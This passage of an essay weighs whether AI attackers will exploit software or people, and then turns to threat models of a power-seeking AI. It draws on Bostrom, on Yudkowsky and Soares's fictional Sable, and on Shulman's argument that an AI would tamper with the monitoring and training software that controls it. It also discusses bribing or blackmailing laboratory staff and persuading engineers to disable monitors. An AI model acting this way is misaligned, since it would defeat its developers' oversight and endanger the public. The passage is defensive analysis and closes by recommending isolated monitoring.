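In a fast jump, a five-month lead gives the freight company time to install about three rounds of fixes at the median pace. Every fix its software makers publish also helps attackers find the flaw, since AI can work backwards from a patch to an exploit. A company that falls behind on installing fixes could therefore be worse off than if the defenders' AI had never found the flaw. A company whose software updates automatically would get most of the benefit.

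People are likely to become the main weakness at the second company. Better code won't stop a caller who persuades the clerk to approve his login, and it may be six months before anyone changes how she logs in. So the prediction that attackers will turn from software to people fits a fast jump led by defenders better than it fits any of the other five cases, but only for companies that install fixes quickly.

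Five years would give a careful company time to protect both its software and its people. It could replace old programs, issue hardware keys, limit its employees' permissions and rehearse the new rules. Another company might do none of this, and attackers could get in by whichever route was easier.

Defenders could also lose their lead if attackers stole a model through an employee at an AI laboratory. *Existential Cybersecurity Risks and AI*, a research agenda its writer labels as brainstorming, argues that stolen or openly released models are orders of magnitude harder to secure than private ones. It calls for better hiring, training and access management at these laboratories, because one careless or disgruntled employee may be enough to cause a theft. If a spy obtained the strongest model by bribing an engineer, the attacks that followed might target software almost entirely. Breach statistics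 would then show thousands of exploited flaws and only one bribed engineer, even though the bribe made the other attacks possible.

### Equal access

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that if attackers and defenders get the same AI on the same day, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. In a fast intelligence explosion, both sides could finish searching for flaws within weeks, but companies would then learn of flaws much faster than they could install fixes. The model leaves out this delay, which would extend the attackers' advantage until installation caught up.

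In a slow intelligence explosion, more companies could keep up with new software flaws. Attackers might behave much as they do today, exploiting software at companies that patch late and deceiving people at companies that patch promptly.

Equal access also increases the number of capable attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. Suppose each criminal group has a 1% chance of breaking into the freight company in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten independent groups and about 63% with a hundred. This would hold whether the groups target people or software, so wider access could make both routes more dangerous without changing which is more dangerous.

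A close race may also weaken security at the laboratories. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Patel about how AI might take power from people, the researcher Carl Shulman said that companies only months apart have a reason to accept more risk, because a reckless company may overtake a cautious one. A country with a lead of a year or two could hold back without being overtaken, but nobody could build up a lead that long in an intelligence explosion that took six months.

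### When the attacker is an AI seeking power

An AI that sought power for itself would already be running on its developer's computers, doing work the developer had assigned it, whereas a criminal group has to get into its victim's computers. Three influential accounts of such an AI treat hacking and manipulation rather differently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the two separately. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

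- improving its own intelligence
- planning and strategy
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technological research
- economic productivity

Bostrom expects manipulation to help the AI win support and get people to do what it wants. Hacking would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Either could help it escape human control, and the summary does not rank them. In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open. To prepare in secret, it must deceive the people who supervise it, even if every later step is technical.

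He also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could therefore be a better hacker than any person or state and still lack the hacking superpower if thousands of other AI systems were defending the same networks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they compare a conflict with such an AI to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry could not have listed the weapons that would defeat it. On this view, there is little point in asking whether the AI would target software or people, because it might use a method nobody has thought of.

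However, their fictional example begins with computer security. An AI called Sable gets past its safety guardrails, secretly steals a copy of itself and runs the copy where nobody is monitoring it. It acquires the means to overpower humanity only later.

### Why Shulman puts computers first

Shulman gives a more specific reason to worry about intrusion. He told Patel that before an AI could openly seize territory or command armed robots, it would have had to do many things its developers never wanted. They would normally have noticed such behaviour and trained it away. So if an AI gets that far, their control over it must have failed earlier.

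All of those controls run on computers. One program adjusts the AI during training, another might examine its internal workings for signs of deception, and others restrict what it can do on the internet. An AI that broke into the machines it ran on could alter these programs. If its developers had asked it to help design the next generation of AI, it could also plant weaknesses in that. Patel pointed to Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, who showed when he received the Turing Award that he could give himself secret access to Unix machines.

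After that, the developers might see only good news while something quite different went on behind it, which Shulman compares to a Potemkin village. The AI would not need to escape to another computer, and it might do better to stay, because the world has few giant data centres and people would keep building more of them for an AI they trusted. The decisive break-in could therefore go unnoticed, long before anything that looked like a takeover.

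Events since 2023 make parts of this argument easier to believe. Before attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in the company's own systems, and Anthropic's models now lead about a quarter of its AI research and development. But OpenAI's agents were trying to complete a test, and neither case shows an AI seeking lasting power.

The argument shows that computers would be the most important target, but an attacker can reach a computer through the person who runs it. An AI that persuaded an engineer to switch off the monitoring software would get the same result as one that found a flaw in that software. Shulman also argues that an AI with plenty of intelligence and few physical resources would favour methods that depend mainly on knowledge, such as hacking. But persuasion needs hardly any equipment either, so this gives no reason to expect the AI to choose hacking over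 persuasion.

Shulman doubts that persuasion would be enough by itself. When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could flood countries with propaganda and destroy their morale, Shulman replied that this was not guaranteed to be a "magic weapon" and that people strongly resist persuasion. He thought it might tip the balance as one tool among several.

That remark concerns whole populations. Deceiving one engineer in an afternoon is a different task, and the persuasion experiments provide little evidence about it. Shulman also expects that a superhuman AI could argue and negotiate far better than any politician, helped by secrets stolen from the other side. His view is compatible with an AI breaking into computers partly to learn what to offer people or what they fear.

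### Bargains, payments and threats

An AI could get help from people without deceiving them. Shulman suggests that it could hire people with stolen money, perhaps cryptocurrency. It could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in exchange for land and data centres. It could also threaten a government or an individual leader. He thinks tens of billions of stolen dollars would not pay for a national army. But $10 billion would pay for 10,000 bribes of $1 million each, probably more than enough to offer one to everyone with important access at the leading AI laboratories. Many would refuse or report the offer, but one acceptance might be enough.

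*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists sincere promises, along with deception and blackmail, as ways AIs could recruit human allies. The AIs might say, truthfully, that they expect to end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Shulman compares this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were its local enemies, who had allied with a small Spanish force, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them too. These allies had their own reasons to fight, so nobody had to deceive them to recruit them.

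This is social engineering if the attacker pressures or deceives the target. A threat to publish an administrator's private messages would count. So would a payment from an AI posing as a human client, because the administrator would not know whom she was helping. An administrator who accepted an AI's open offer, understanding exactly what it wanted, would be a corrupt insider rather than a victim of social engineering.

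The distinction affects which defences work. Call-back checks and hardware keys don't help if the freight company's clerk wants to let the attacker in, because she has the key. Narrow permissions and a second approver still limit the damage, though the attacker can approach the second approver too.

A laboratory could therefore eliminate almost all social engineering and still be vulnerable through its staff. People matter more in the hardest cases than the evidence on deception alone suggests. AI also reduces the cost of a genuine bribe less than that of a deceptive phone call, because most of the bribe's cost is the money itself. That expense would discourage an ordinary criminal much more than it would discourage an AI that could steal billions.

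### If AI improves gradually

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems to assume a sharp break between AI systems that are weak enough to study safely and the first system that could defeat humanity. If capability grows gradually, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. People would also have time to react to job losses, scams and other visible harms. Laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could monitor stronger ones for signs of malice.

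The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence would bring correspondingly greater power, according to *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence would be to a person as a person is to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice, but this has not given them control over mice.

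However, AI may not need to exceed human ability to be dangerous. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. If each copy were only as good as a competent professional, some could study a laboratory's software while others got to know its staff. The number is very uncertain because it relies on assumptions made several years ago about computing costs, but the argument would hold even if the number were much smaller.

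Kraus replies to such scenarios that humans could also have billions of capable AI agents on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not know how to keep those agents loyal, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus finds this too pessimistic, since the agents might not need to be perfectly loyal to prevent widespread collusion. A further difficulty, from Shulman's argument, is that an AI monitoring another AI is itself software that the other might break into.

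A gradual rise still makes a practical difference, because weaknesses in both software and human procedures take time to fix, and a lack of time weakens human procedures the most. If the rise takes years, a laboratory can test its rules for approving changes, find out how people get round them and try again. If it takes only a few months, the laboratory would largely have to rely on the procedures it had at the start.

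### Whether any system could resist

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for provable security implies that some systems could resist any attacker. Nintil argues more broadly that superior intelligence does not guarantee success. Someone in the tenth century could not have foreseen air conditioning, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then. We now know the laws of physics roughly, so in the essay's view we can foresee most of the main things an AI might try. Its prediction is that the first moves will be "hacking, bribing, and impersonating", which are familiar enough to prepare for.

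It also points out that the risk depends on the world the AI is in. A data centre in seventeenth-century London could achieve little, however intelligent its software, because it would have no computer networks to enter and no way to email anyone. An equally intelligent AI would have less chance of success in a society that was harder to hack, bribe and deceive.

But familiar physics can still have effects that nobody expected. Security researchers have recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with it. The phone's power draw changed slightly as it used the key, and the light varied with the power draw. A proof about the phone's software would not have covered the speakers. Defenders can add such effects to their assumptions once they know about them, but an AI might find the next one before they do.

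A power-seeking AI could also look for another target. One verified program doesn't protect a laboratory whose staff also use an old file server. If software did become impossible to break, the AI would have to rely more on people. The objection therefore gives some support to the view that people will become the main weakness, even if unbreakable software would make a takeover less likely.

People may also be impossible to predict perfectly, since small differences in mood or circumstances can change what someone does, but this protects them less than it seems to. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot will be manageable, without predicting every bounce. Similarly, a manipulator who couldn't predict an engineer's answer could ask a harmless question first and adjust to whatever the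 engineer said.

### Whether the ranking matters

An attacker that can target both people and software may not care which is better in general, and it can use one ability to gain another. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a commenter observes that an AI could use great skill at manipulation to get human researchers to improve it, or use hacking to obtain money and then pay for their help. An attacker could also trick someone into revealing a password, then use that person's email account to deceive others more convincingly. Whether such an attack targeted people or software might then depend mostly on how the terms are defined.

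The ranking still matters to a defender with a limited budget. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of getting into a laboratory's control systems through software and an independent 20% chance through people. Its chance of succeeding by at least one route is 44%. Closing the software route would leave a 20% chance, and closing the human route would leave 30%. Halving both chances would leave about 24% and might cost much less than closing either route completely.

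So the laboratory should compare how much each improvement would reduce the total and how much work it would take. If a week spent on approval rules would halve the 20%, while a year of rewriting code would halve the 30%, the rules should come first, even though software is the greater danger.

These figures are also based on a single attempt at each route. An AI that could keep trying unnoticed would eventually get in through whatever weakness remained, so it is very important to detect failed attempts. In Shulman's scenario, the AI's first successful attack may alter the software that people use to detect them. A laboratory could reduce that risk by keeping some of its monitoring on separate computers that the AI can't reach, and having it run by people who don't take instructions through any system the AI can reach.
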